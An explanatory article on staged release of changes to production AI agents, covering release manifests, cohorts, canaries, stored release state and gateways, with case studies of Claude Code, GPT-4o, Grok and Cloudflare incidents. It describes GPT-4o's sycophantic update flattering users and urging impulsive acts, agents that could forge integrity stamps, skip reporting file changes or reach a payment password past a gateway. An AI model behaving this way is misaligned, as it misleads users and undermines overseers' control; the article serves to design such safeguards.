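# Staged release of changes to AI agents in production: cohorts, approval and release state

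## What counts as a change in an agent's behaviour, and what does releasing one involve?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. It reads a request, calls a tool (such as a database lookup or a payment service), reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or passes it to a person. Companies run agents in production, meaning on real work for customers, and keep changing them. Staged release means applying a change to a small, chosen part of that work first, watching the results, and extending it to more work only if the results are good. Software companies have released ordinary programs this way for years. With agents, a difficulty arises before the release begins, because it is often unclear whether anything has changed.

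A hypothetical company handles customer support for many online shops, and its agent receives 20,000 refund requests a day. So far the agent has only drafted replies. It looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and writes an answer. An employee then reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and makes any payment by hand. The company now wants to give the agent a tool that lets it pay refunds directly. The tool is a small engineering change, but it means that a mistake could send out money the company may not recover, whereas an employee can deal with a bad draft in a minute or two.

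### The parts of an agent

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a whole software system whose behaviour comes from the model, control logic, stored state and connections to other services working together. On this view, the refund agent has six parts.

| Part | What it does | An example change | What follows for refund requests |
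|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text and chooses the next step | A newer version replaces the old one | The agent starts to treat "it came late and I'm annoyed" as a request for money back |
| Prompt | Holds the standing instructions | An employee adds a line asking for generosity towards long-standing customers | The agent approves requests that miss the 30-day limit |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier conversations and policy documents for lookup | A note that one customer "always gets a refund" survives from an old chat | The agent checks that customer's next request less closely |
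| Tools | Connect the agent to other systems | The order lookup starts to return prices without tax | Refund amounts come out too low |
| Orchestration code | Runs the loop of model calls and tool calls | A step limit in a settings file goes from 5 to 20 | The agent keeps trying on cases it used to pass to a person |
| Constraints | Limit the agent through permissions and caps that other software applies | The agent gains access to a customer's orders at other shops | The agent turns down a refund because of a dispute elsewhere |

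Orchestration is the only item in the table that is itself code, but much of it depends on settings and third-party libraries, which can change while the company's own code stays the same. A behaviour change is therefore any change to the model, prompt, tools, memory, settings or permissions that can alter what the agent does. An ordinary release process starts when a programmer submits new code, so it would miss most of the changes in the table. To close part of this gap, OpenAI advises developers to treat prompt edits like code, with tests, review, release tags and a way to roll back.

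Prompt edits deserve attention because they look harmless. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes an agent that approves product reviews for publication. The team edits the prompt so that the agent stops sending angry but acceptable reviews to a human moderator. The pass rate on 200 test cases rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. However, the agent also begins to publish reviews that contain personal data, in 3 of the 20 cases that test for it, while the old version published none. The new instruction about angry reviews conflicted with the old one about personal data, and the overall pass rate hid the problem. Song constructed these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they do not show how often it happens, though he reports seeing the pattern repeatedly in practice.

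### Changes that nobody on the team made

Much of what alters an agent comes from outside the company. Model providers offer floating labels, such as "gemini-flash-latest", which point to the current version of a model. Google moved that label to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May (Google, 2026). An agent that called the label on 18 May and again on 20 May used two different models, even though nobody at the company had changed the agent. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before such a move, and advises developers to use a specific stable model for most production applications.

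A specific model name is safer, but the provider can still point it at a different model. On 9 March 2026 Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its exact name, "gemini-3-pro-preview", at the 3.1 version. Google warned of this in its public changelog on 26 February, eleven days earlier, although its documentation sets at least two weeks' notice for preview models. It may have sent an email sooner. Because the old name still worked, an agent that used it would have kept running on a different model, with no error message to alert anyone.

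Pinning guards against this by fixing a workload (a class of work the agent handles, such as refund requests from one shop) or a session to one exact version instead of a moving label. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide strongly recommends pinning in production because even two snapshots (frozen versions) from the same model family can produce different results. What counts as a pinned name depends on the provider. From Anthropic's 4.6 generation onwards, an undated name refers to a fixed snapshot, while for earlier models the short undated name points to the most recent dated snapshot. A pin doesn't last forever, because providers retire old models. Song treats a migration forced by a provider as a separate release, with the replacement model pinned and tested afresh.

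Outside changes can also come from sources other than models. A shop rewrites its refund policy, or the owner of an order database renames a field. If the field for earlier refunds disappeared from the lookup and the agent read the blank as "no earlier refund", it would approve a second one. Song demonstrated the same fault in a small program, without a language model, that allocated electrical power across two data centres. The program treated a missing record as zero capacity, so it reported a 200-kilowatt shortage that the evidence did not support.

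All of these are changes to an agent. Agents also change other systems. When a coding agent rewrites a company's payment software, the company has a new version of that software to release, but the agent itself has not changed. Ge and colleagues make the same distinction and leave agents that do software work for others out of their survey. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that edits its own prompt or keeps lessons from one task to the next, because the agent is changing itself. Song lets such an agent propose an edit to its prompt, tools or routing but not put it into production. The edit enters the normal release process as a candidate, meaning a version that the team proposes for release. He also forbids an automatic optimiser to alter the criteria used to score it. These restrictions seem right, since an edit is no safer for customers when an agent wrote it.

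### The release manifest

With six parts moving separately, "version 15 of the agent" means little unless someone writes down what is in it. A release manifest is that list: the exact versions of every part that make up one release. Song makes the manifest the unit of rollback, so that a team going back to an earlier version restores the whole set together and does not put an old prompt on top of a new model. A short one for the refund agent might look like this:

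```
release:          refund-agent 15
model:            example-model-2026-08-14
prompt:           refund-instructions 31
memory:           customer-notes-format 4
policy_texts:     shop-policies 2026-09-28
tools:            order-lookup 3.2, draft-reply 5.0, pay-refund 1.0
orchestration:    agent-runner 8.4.1, step limit 5
constraints:      pay-refund at most $50 per request
new_permissions:  pay-refund
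test_report:      refund-tests 12, run of 2026-10-01
rollback_to:      refund-agent 14
```

Release 14 is the incumbent, the version now in use, and release 15 is the candidate. The model line gives a dated name because a floating label would make the rest of the list unreliable. The lines for new permissions and for the rollback version follow an example manifest in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a speculative proposal used here only for its form. A reviewer can see from the permissions line alone that this release adds the ability to make payments. Ge and colleagues describe AgentRiskBOM, a tool that compares the permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies of successive versions. They note that it informs a review but does not enforce the outcome.

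The memory line is the manifest's weak point because it can fix the format of the notes but not their content, which grows with every conversation. Two requests made a week apart under release 15 may therefore reach slightly different agents. Song partly addresses this with a "run manifest", which ties a single execution to its release, inputs, tool responses and control decisions. When a customer complains about a payment, an employee can then find out which release made the payment and what information the agent had. The release manifest also doesn't record which shops may use release 15 today. This is the release state, which the company stores separately, outside the model.

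### Deployment, release and promotion

Deployment means installing a version so that it can run, whether or not it reaches any user. Release means letting that version handle real work, for some or all workloads. Promotion moves a candidate to its next stage or to a wider group. Engineers use these words inconsistently. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), an account of practice at Microsoft, defines deployment as the process of releasing a build to users, which combines deployment and release. For an agent that can pay out money, most of the checking happens between those two steps.

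On Monday, say, the company installs release 15 next to release 14. All 20,000 requests still go to release 14, so the company has deployed the candidate but not released it. On Tuesday it begins a shadow run, in which the candidate works on copies of real requests while its outputs and actions have no effect. The surrounding software records and blocks each refund that release 15 attempts. This protects customers' money, but customers don't see the replies either, so the company cannot learn how they would respond. Song raises a related problem with offline simulators. Once a candidate takes a path that no earlier run took, the recorded tool responses no longer apply. Partly for this reason, he wants a live trial to confirm any improvement that a simulator shows.

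In that live trial, called a canary, the team releases the change to a small group and monitors it against limits set beforehand. A canary on 1% of requests would cover 200 a day. If release 15 pays wrongly once in every 200 requests, a full release would make about 100 bad payments on the first day, and the canary would make about one. But one bad payment in a day is easy to miss or dismiss as bad luck.

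A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without a new installation. The company could deploy release 15 everywhere with the payment tool switched off, then switch it on for one shop. Microsoft describes how such controls can be combined, with a risky feature going to internal users first, a flag exposing it only on certain installations, and each user there still having to opt in. Rollback means returning a group to an earlier version, here release 14. This nearly always ends the harm if the program only displays things, but if it pays refunds, rollback stops new payments by the faulty version without undoing those already made.

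### Where the practice comes from

Microsoft calls its approach to releases progressive exposure. A new version goes first to the people with the highest tolerance for risk, usually the company's own staff, and then to wider groups, called rings, until everyone has it. One Microsoft team uses five rings, from internal users at a single site to "everyone else". The release pauses between rings for a period called bake time, because some faults take hours to appear. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most, provided the period includes a full business day if use peaks during business hours.

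Xia and colleagues point out, however, that the people in early rings are mostly volunteers and enthusiasts, so they do not resemble the users who come later. A team using rings also compares its measurements with the previous week's, which may have included a holiday. Because of this noise, simple monitoring can typically detect only large shifts, of around 10% or more. Online experiments solve this by randomly assigning users to the old or new version over the same days, so that holidays and other outside factors affect both groups alike. They can often detect changes below 1%. But a trustworthy experiment needs a random sample of ordinary users, which exposes them to untested software.

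In controlled rollout, which Xia and colleagues introduced, the team runs an experiment inside each ring. Randomly chosen users in the ring get the new version and the others keep the old one. If the results meet criteria that the team fixed in advance, everyone in that ring gets the new version and a new experiment starts in the next ring.

The paper's best example concerns Word on Android phones. In 2017 the Word team tried opening documents in a zoomed-in "mobile view" by default, and the volunteers who sent comments mostly said they loved it. In the experiment, however, engagement rose only among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of the users, and fell among those who just opened and read them. Switches back to another view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13%. The team redesigned the feature. If it had relied on the comments alone, it would probably have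 shipped something that most of its users did not want. The paper was written by people who worked, or had worked, in the Microsoft group that runs the experimentation platform, so it is not an independent test of the method.

### What differs for agents

An agent's output varies between runs, so the same release can approve a refund request and then refuse an identical one. Song notes that this happens even at zero temperature, the setting meant to remove randomness, because processing requests in batches on the provider's computers causes small rounding differences. One successful test therefore proves little. Output also varies between model snapshots, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide tells developers to measure performance constantly.

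Quality is also much harder to score. The guardrails that Xia and colleagues use for Office include crash rate and loading time, which software can measure. A refund agent can answer politely in two seconds, log no errors, and still pay the wrong amount. Someone has to judge whether each decision was right. Most companies can't do that by hand for 20,000 requests a day, so they check a sample or use a second language model as the grader. The grader's judgments also vary between runs, and Song warns that it shares the biases of the models it grades.

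Rolling back an agent does not undo its effects outside the program, such as payments and emails. An agent may also be partway through a job when a new version arrives. Anthropic faced this problem with its Research system, in which one agent assigns searches to several others that run at the same time. According to Ge and colleagues, the company kept the old and new versions running side by side and shifted traffic gradually, so that jobs already under way could continue.

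Some companies have already used staged release for agents. Ge and colleagues also describe a framework at Nubank, a digital bank, which combines versioned prompts, offline tests, progressive rollout and transfer to a human, and they count five reported customer-support deployments. They are more cautious about a written procedure in which an agent change goes through replay, a sandbox (an isolated test environment), a canary and an independent review before wider release. This procedure follows the path of release 15 fairly closely, but its effectiveness has not yet been tested.

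## What has gone wrong when behaviour changes reached users?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published an account of a behaviour change that they withdrew after it reached users. All three were responding to critics, so the accounts are not neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI gave dates, causes and some test results, while xAI gave only a few short paragraphs. Release notes and outside reports allow some checking, and on one point they don't match the company's account.

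### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, which had not themselves changed. Anthropic had lowered the default for how long the model reasons, introduced a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and added a prompt line that limited the length of its replies.

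The first change lowered the default for Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it is slower and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high, and for some users the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks at that setting, so the team knew it was giving up some quality and considered the trade-off worthwhile.

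Many users disagreed. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box so that people could opt out. One programmer replied that they hadn't known about the new default until output quality dropped sharply, and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the default to high and called the original decision the wrong tradeoff.

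The release notes suggest a later end date for individual subscribers. The 7 April entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records the return of high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, API-key users, and people who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services, but it does not mention the individual plans, Pro and Max. According to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, subscribers on those plans got the high default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in version 2.1.117. Anthropic's weekly summary lists the same change. That version came after the 20 April release, which Anthropic said had resolved everything. If the notes are right, Max subscribers had the lower default for at least 47 days.

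It is also unclear when the change to medium effort began. The notes for 4 March, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, list only Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6, so Pro subscribers either moved to medium at another time or were left out of the notes. The same update removed Opus 4 and 4.1, and users who had pinned either model were moved to Opus 4.6. A Max subscriber could therefore get a different model and medium effort on the same day. These notes and Anthropic's account are not enough to work out which users had which default on 1 April, but a stored release state would answer that in one lookup.

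Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March, in a change meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Between calls, Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the conversation (a cache), which makes the next call cheaper. The copy expires if the user is away for long enough, and the service then has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. The bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn of the session as well. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected.

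The refund agent could have the same fault. It might decide on Monday to hold a payment because the customer's photo shows a different product. When the customer writes again on Tuesday, the agent would still have the conversation but no longer have its reason for holding the payment.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an idle hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested public versions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

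Anthropic called the idle session a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, used such sessions routinely. He had 11 of them open when he read the account, and he estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left for an hour or longer than in recently started ones. His habits may not be typical, but tests that used only new sessions would miss most of his use.

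The length limit lasted four days, the shortest of the three problems. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. When the company released it on 16 April, it also added a line to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions) that told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The team had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss on its evaluations (scored sets of test tasks). During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limit, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

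### What the 3% measured

Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one evaluation out of a larger set, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* are too broad in calling it a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks, explain whether it meant 3% or three percentage points, or report figures for the other evaluations. The figure also covers only the length limit, so the combined effect of the three changes remains unknown. The same drop in two models is decent evidence that the length limit did some harm, but it doesn't show how much worse Claude Code became for its users.

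InfoQ also treats as confirmed a Reddit user's claim that the instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic removed them. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the wording of the line Anthropic withdrew, so the user and the company could both be right.

### Why it looked like a vague decline

Each change affected different people on different dates. The table follows three imaginary users who stay on Opus 4.6 and install every update on the day it comes out. The dates for the Max subscriber come from the release notes.

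| Dates | Team customer, default effort, short sessions | Max subscriber, default effort, often returns to old sessions | Team customer who chose high effort by hand, short sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort | No problem |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort | Medium effort and caching bug | No problem |
| 7–9 April | No problem | Medium effort and caching bug | No problem |
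| 10–15 April | No problem | Medium effort | No problem |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | Medium effort and length limit | Length limit |

On 8 April, the Team customer on the default would have reported that Claude Code was working again, while the Max subscriber would have said it was as bad as ever. The customer who had chosen high effort would have wondered why others were complaining. Someone reading all three reports together would have seen inconsistent complaints.

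This sort of fault is also hard to see in averages. Anthropic has not published the share of sessions that the caching bug affected. If it was one in ten, and bad results in those sessions doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 11%, which a team could easily attribute to harder tasks.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. When a user on Hacker News complained of rushed work, Cherny asked for an example so the team could check whether it was a real issue or "within variance". The question was fair, since an agent's output varies anyway, but it is hard to answer without a group of users who stayed on the old version for comparison. The company does not mention such a group.

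Some users tried to answer this question from their own logs. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, in which the agent shifted from researching first towards editing first. This fits the complaints, although Anthropic's account does not verify all of her claims. In reply to an analysis of this kind, Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had started to hide the model's reasoning, so locally stored transcripts no longer contained it in raw form.

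Internal use was a poor check partly because many staff ran a version built for testing new features rather than the one customers had. Evaluations detected the loss from lower effort, and Anthropic accepted that loss. They were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limit. Anthropic doesn't explain why they missed the caching bug, but a test that opens a new session, completes a task and stops would not trigger a fault that occurs only after an hour's pause.

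Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised that more staff would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to give any change that could trade off against intelligence a gradual rollout and a soak period (another name for bake time). The last promise leaves a gap. Anthropic had regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement, so a team that classified changes by their expected effects might release the same change again without a gradual rollout or soak period.

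The company also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but it missed the bug with Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew this code contained a bug and gave no figure for false alarms.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o was closer to a chatbot than to an agent that handles refunds, but the update went through most of the same release steps as a change to such an agent would.

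According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Late in training, a model writes answers, software scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

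Before launch, offline tests in areas such as maths, coding and chat generally looked fine, and the small number of users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm caused by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles for model behaviour discourage it.

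The doubts came from experienced staff who talked to each new model before release. Some felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

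The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, even if its answers have not improved. OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the right signals, though it did not give this explanation. The refund company could easily make the same mistake. If it judges release 15 by customer satisfaction, an agent that pays every claim may get the best score, and adding more customers to the test would not fix this.

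The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Goldman (2025) reported that the company had announced the rollback was complete and that chief executive Sam Altman had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". Most users therefore had the update for three or four days.

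OpenAI monitored the update for two days only after everyone had received it. If it had held the release at 5% of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have used the sycophantic version. It is less certain that complaints from that 5% would have been enough to stop the release, since the earlier small test had produced good results.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a post reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Willison (2025) found this explanation thin but likened the longer account that followed to a good post-mortem of an outage. There, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. This may help less than the other measures, since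 volunteers who sign up because they enjoy a product, like those who praised Word's mobile view, may be slow to object to flattery.

### Grok's prompt, May 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to VentureBeat, even a question about why business software is hard to replace could trigger such replies.

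According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The person bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company did not mention any testing. A simple test would surely have caught the fault, but someone able to bypass the review could probably have bypassed the test too.

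Users and journalists posted screenshots of the strange replies. xAI published its statement on Thursday 15 May, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change. xAI did not say when it did so, but the fault lasted at most about two days. It also did not reveal who made the change, what the new text was or how it got past the review. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence without access to the record of who edited its prompt.

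In response, xAI started to publish Grok's prompts, promised extra checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the extra checks could have prevented the change. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot an edit if the published text is the one the bot uses, and a monitoring team can only shorten an incident that has already begun.

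There is reason to doubt the checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, and The Decoder (2025) drew the same comparison. Two such incidents in about three months suggest that whatever xAI did after the first still allowed unauthorised changes. Requiring review of every edit does little if the software will load an unreviewed prompt. At the refund company, an employee could edit the prompt at night and tell the agent to approve everything. The agent would probably obey, though the payment software would still enforce the $50 cap.

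### Cloudflare's configuration file, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and much of it failed for about three hours on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025) explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query supplied a file of traits that help to identify automated traffic, and the longer file exceeded a limit of 200 entries and crashed the software that read it. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network at once. Because it was introducing the database change gradually, some files were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. The gradual rollout made the fault harder to recognise and didn't protect any users, because every machine received the bad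 files.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that the company released software in stages, beginning with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. A different configuration change caused another outage on 5 December. In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it now also stages configuration changes for the products that handle customer traffic, with automatic rollback. It expects that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic, though this is not a test result. An agent's prompts, policy texts and settings are also configuration. A refund company that staged its model releases but sent each new policy file to every shop at once would have the same gap.

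### Which controls could have helped

All of these companies could restore an earlier version once they knew what to restore, but working that out often took most of the time. Cloudflare's staff took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause, and less than an hour to replace it.

The judgements in the table are inferences from the companies' accounts, because no company reran its failure with a different control in place. "Cohort" means a staged release that starts with a small group. "Approval" means that the software blocks the change until a named person agrees to it.

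| Case | Cohort | Test | Approval | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower effort | Probably, if similar users had stayed on high for comparison | No. Tests showed a small loss and the team accepted it | Only if the approver had valued quality over speed | Yes. It was one setting, but the decision took 34 days |
| Claude Code: caching bug | Only if the team had counted resumed sessions separately | Yes, a test that paused for an hour and then ran several turns | No. Several reviewers had passed the code | Partly. Staff first had to find the cause |
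| Claude Code: length limit | Doubtful. The loss may have been too small to see in a small group | Yes. A broader set of evaluations found it later | Only if approval had required those evaluations | Yes, after four days |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Partly. A longer pause would have exposed fewer people, but the small A/B test looked good | Yes, a test for sycophancy | Yes, if the testers' doubts had been enough to block the launch | Partly. It ended the behaviour but could not undo its effects on users |
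| Grok: unauthorised prompt | Only if the software had forced every prompt change through it | Only on the same condition | Yes. This was the control that failed | Partly. Users had already seen the replies |
| Cloudflare: oversized file | Yes, if each new file had gone to a few machines first | Yes, a size check before sending | No. Nobody could approve a new file every few minutes | Yes, once staff had identified the file |

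## Where is release state kept, and why is it not left to the model?

The refund company keeps its release state in a small database that the agent cannot write to. The database lists the version and capabilities that each cohort may currently use. A cohort is the set of workloads, users or accounts that receive a version at a given stage. Release state is control data, which software outside the model reads to decide what may run and which the model cannot change. The places where software reads and applies it are called enforcement points. The refund company has two, a router that picks the version and a gateway that passes on tool calls.

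### The release record

Suppose the company lets release 15, the one with the payment tool, serve three pilot shops that together send about 200 refund requests a day. One database record describes the pilot.

| Field | Value | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and revision | refunds-pilot, revision 7 | Ignores any copy with a lower revision number |
| Manifest | refund-agent 15 | Loads exactly the parts in that manifest |
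| Cohort rule | shop ID is on the list pilot-shops 3 | Works out which requests the record covers |
| Stage | canary | Lets replies and payments take effect, or blocks them |
| Enabled tools | order-lookup, draft-reply, pay-refund | Offers these tools and refuses all others |
| Limits | pay-refund: $50 per request, $4,000 per day for the cohort | Refuses a payment that would exceed either limit |
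| Approval reference | approval 212 | Checks that a valid approval covers this release and cohort |
| Expiry | 20 October 2026, 17:00 UTC | Stops using the record after this time |
| Fallback | refund-agent 14 | Gives the cohort this version if the record expires or fails a check |

The record is separate from the manifest because the record changes whenever the company adds a shop or lowers a limit, while the manifest for release 15 stays as it was when the company tested it. If the list of shops were part of the manifest, adding a fourth shop would create a new release with no test results of its own.

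The manifest already caps each payment at $50, and the record may lower that figure but not raise it. The daily limit is needed because many wrong payments could each stay within the cap. Two hundred wrong payments of $50 would cost $10,000 in a day, but the daily limit stops the loss at $4,000. The expiry date is there in case people forget about the pilot. If nobody renews it by 20 October, the three shops go back to release 14.

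A second record covers every shop that has no record of its own. It names release 14, and its list of tools leaves out pay-refund. The database does not allow two records that would let different versions answer the same shop, because the router could not choose between them.

### Stages and permitted moves

| Stage | What happens to real requests | Where the release may go next |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | None reach it, although the company has installed it | Shadow or withdrawn |
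| Shadow | It works on copies, and the gateway blocks its actions | Canary or withdrawn |
| Canary | It handles the cohort in its record | A wider canary, general, back to shadow, or withdrawn |
| General | It handles every shop without a record of its own | Back to canary, or withdrawn |
| Withdrawn | None reach it | Nowhere |

A small program, the release service, makes all changes to the database and rejects any move that the table does not list, so an employee can't take release 15 straight from candidate to general. A withdrawn release can't move to any other stage. A repaired version has different contents, so it gets a new manifest, number 16, and starts as a candidate. When release 15 becomes general, release 14 stays installed as its fallback, and the service blocks the withdrawal of any version still recorded as a fallback.

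*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a working program of this type, Rel(AI)Build. It governs the phases of a coding job, such as design and testing, rather than the release of an agent, but the mechanism is the same. A phase cannot start until the previous one has ended. If agents wrote files during a phase, it cannot end until the changes pass a security scan. Ordinary code checks these conditions, so an agent's arguments cannot override them.

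### One request, from arrival to log

A customer of a pilot shop writes that a $38 lamp arrived broken, and attaches a photo.

1. The support software identifies the shop from the shop's authenticated connection. It ignores the text of the message for this purpose, so a customer who writes "this shop is in the pilot" changes nothing.
2. The router looks up the record that covers the shop and finds revision 7 of the pilot record.
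3. It checks the stage, approval and expiry date, then starts release 15 with the parts in its manifest.
4. The gateway offers the model the three enabled tools. For a shop outside the pilot it would offer two, and the model would see no description of pay-refund.
5. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's policy, decides that the photo shows a broken lamp and calls pay-refund for $38. The gateway reads the record again, finds that the release is still in canary and the amount is within both limits, and sends the payment.
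6. The gateway logs the release, the record's revision number, the tool call and the result.

The second check in step 5 is needed because the agent can take minutes over a request, and an employee may withdraw the release in that time. The check is also needed because a model can still write a call to a tool that step 4 left off the list, for instance when an old note in memory mentions the tool by name. The gateway has to refuse such a call, and it has to be the only program with the password to the payment service. Otherwise, an agent that could run code and read the password could make payments without going through the gateway.

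Step 3 can also catch an unauthorised edit. Rel(AI)Build computes a hash of every part it installs and stops if the hash differs from the one on file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the part changes. If the refund company's router did the same check each time it started a release, it would refuse to load a prompt that somebody had edited overnight, because the prompt would no longer match the manifest. Nobody outside xAI can say whether this check would have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt.

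The gateway writes the log because the agent might leave things out. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, relies on the coding agent to report the files it touches so that each changed file can be linked to a requirement. He acknowledges that this part is an honour system. If the agent doesn't report a change, the program can only flag it after the file has changed.

A declared permission has no effect unless a program enforces it. Rel(AI)Build translates one set of permissions into the formats of seven coding tools. Of these, Claude Code reads the list of allowed tools at the start of a session and rejects calls to anything else, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce little or nothing at this level. Many teams don't declare permissions at all. Madatha searched 10,008 public code repositories and found explicit permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared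 with a third of the files that control automated builds. He warns that his detection method is fragile, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Who may write the record

At the refund company, an employee with a valid approval can send the release service a request to advance a release or widen its cohort. Monitoring software can send only requests to narrow the cohort, lower a limit or withdraw the release, and the agent cannot send any requests.

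ZTE, a telecommunications company, applies a similar separation to agents that turn customer requirements into design documents over more than 200 steps. According to *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model may write the documents but may not rewrite the rules used to judge them. Changing those rules requires a regression check (a rerun of earlier tests) and a person's approval. In a test on 120 cases, the share that finished without human help rose from 50% to 100%. However, ZTE also changed how the agents received specialist knowledge, and it ran the evaluation itself, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of this separation alone.

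User accounts and passwords have to enforce the separation. Rel(AI)Build stamps its list of installed parts with a code computed from the contents and a secret key. By default the key is on the same machine, and any program running under the same user account, such as a coding agent running under a developer's account, can read it and forge a valid stamp. Madatha acknowledges that the default stamp detects accidental changes but not attacks.

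The audit log has a similar weakness, which his description doesn't mention. He calls the log "hash-chained", which normally means that each entry's hash also covers the entry before it. But his published checking procedure hashes each line separately, so somebody could delete a whole line and the check would still pass. The refund company can avoid both problems by keeping the record and the log on a server that the agent's account cannot reach.

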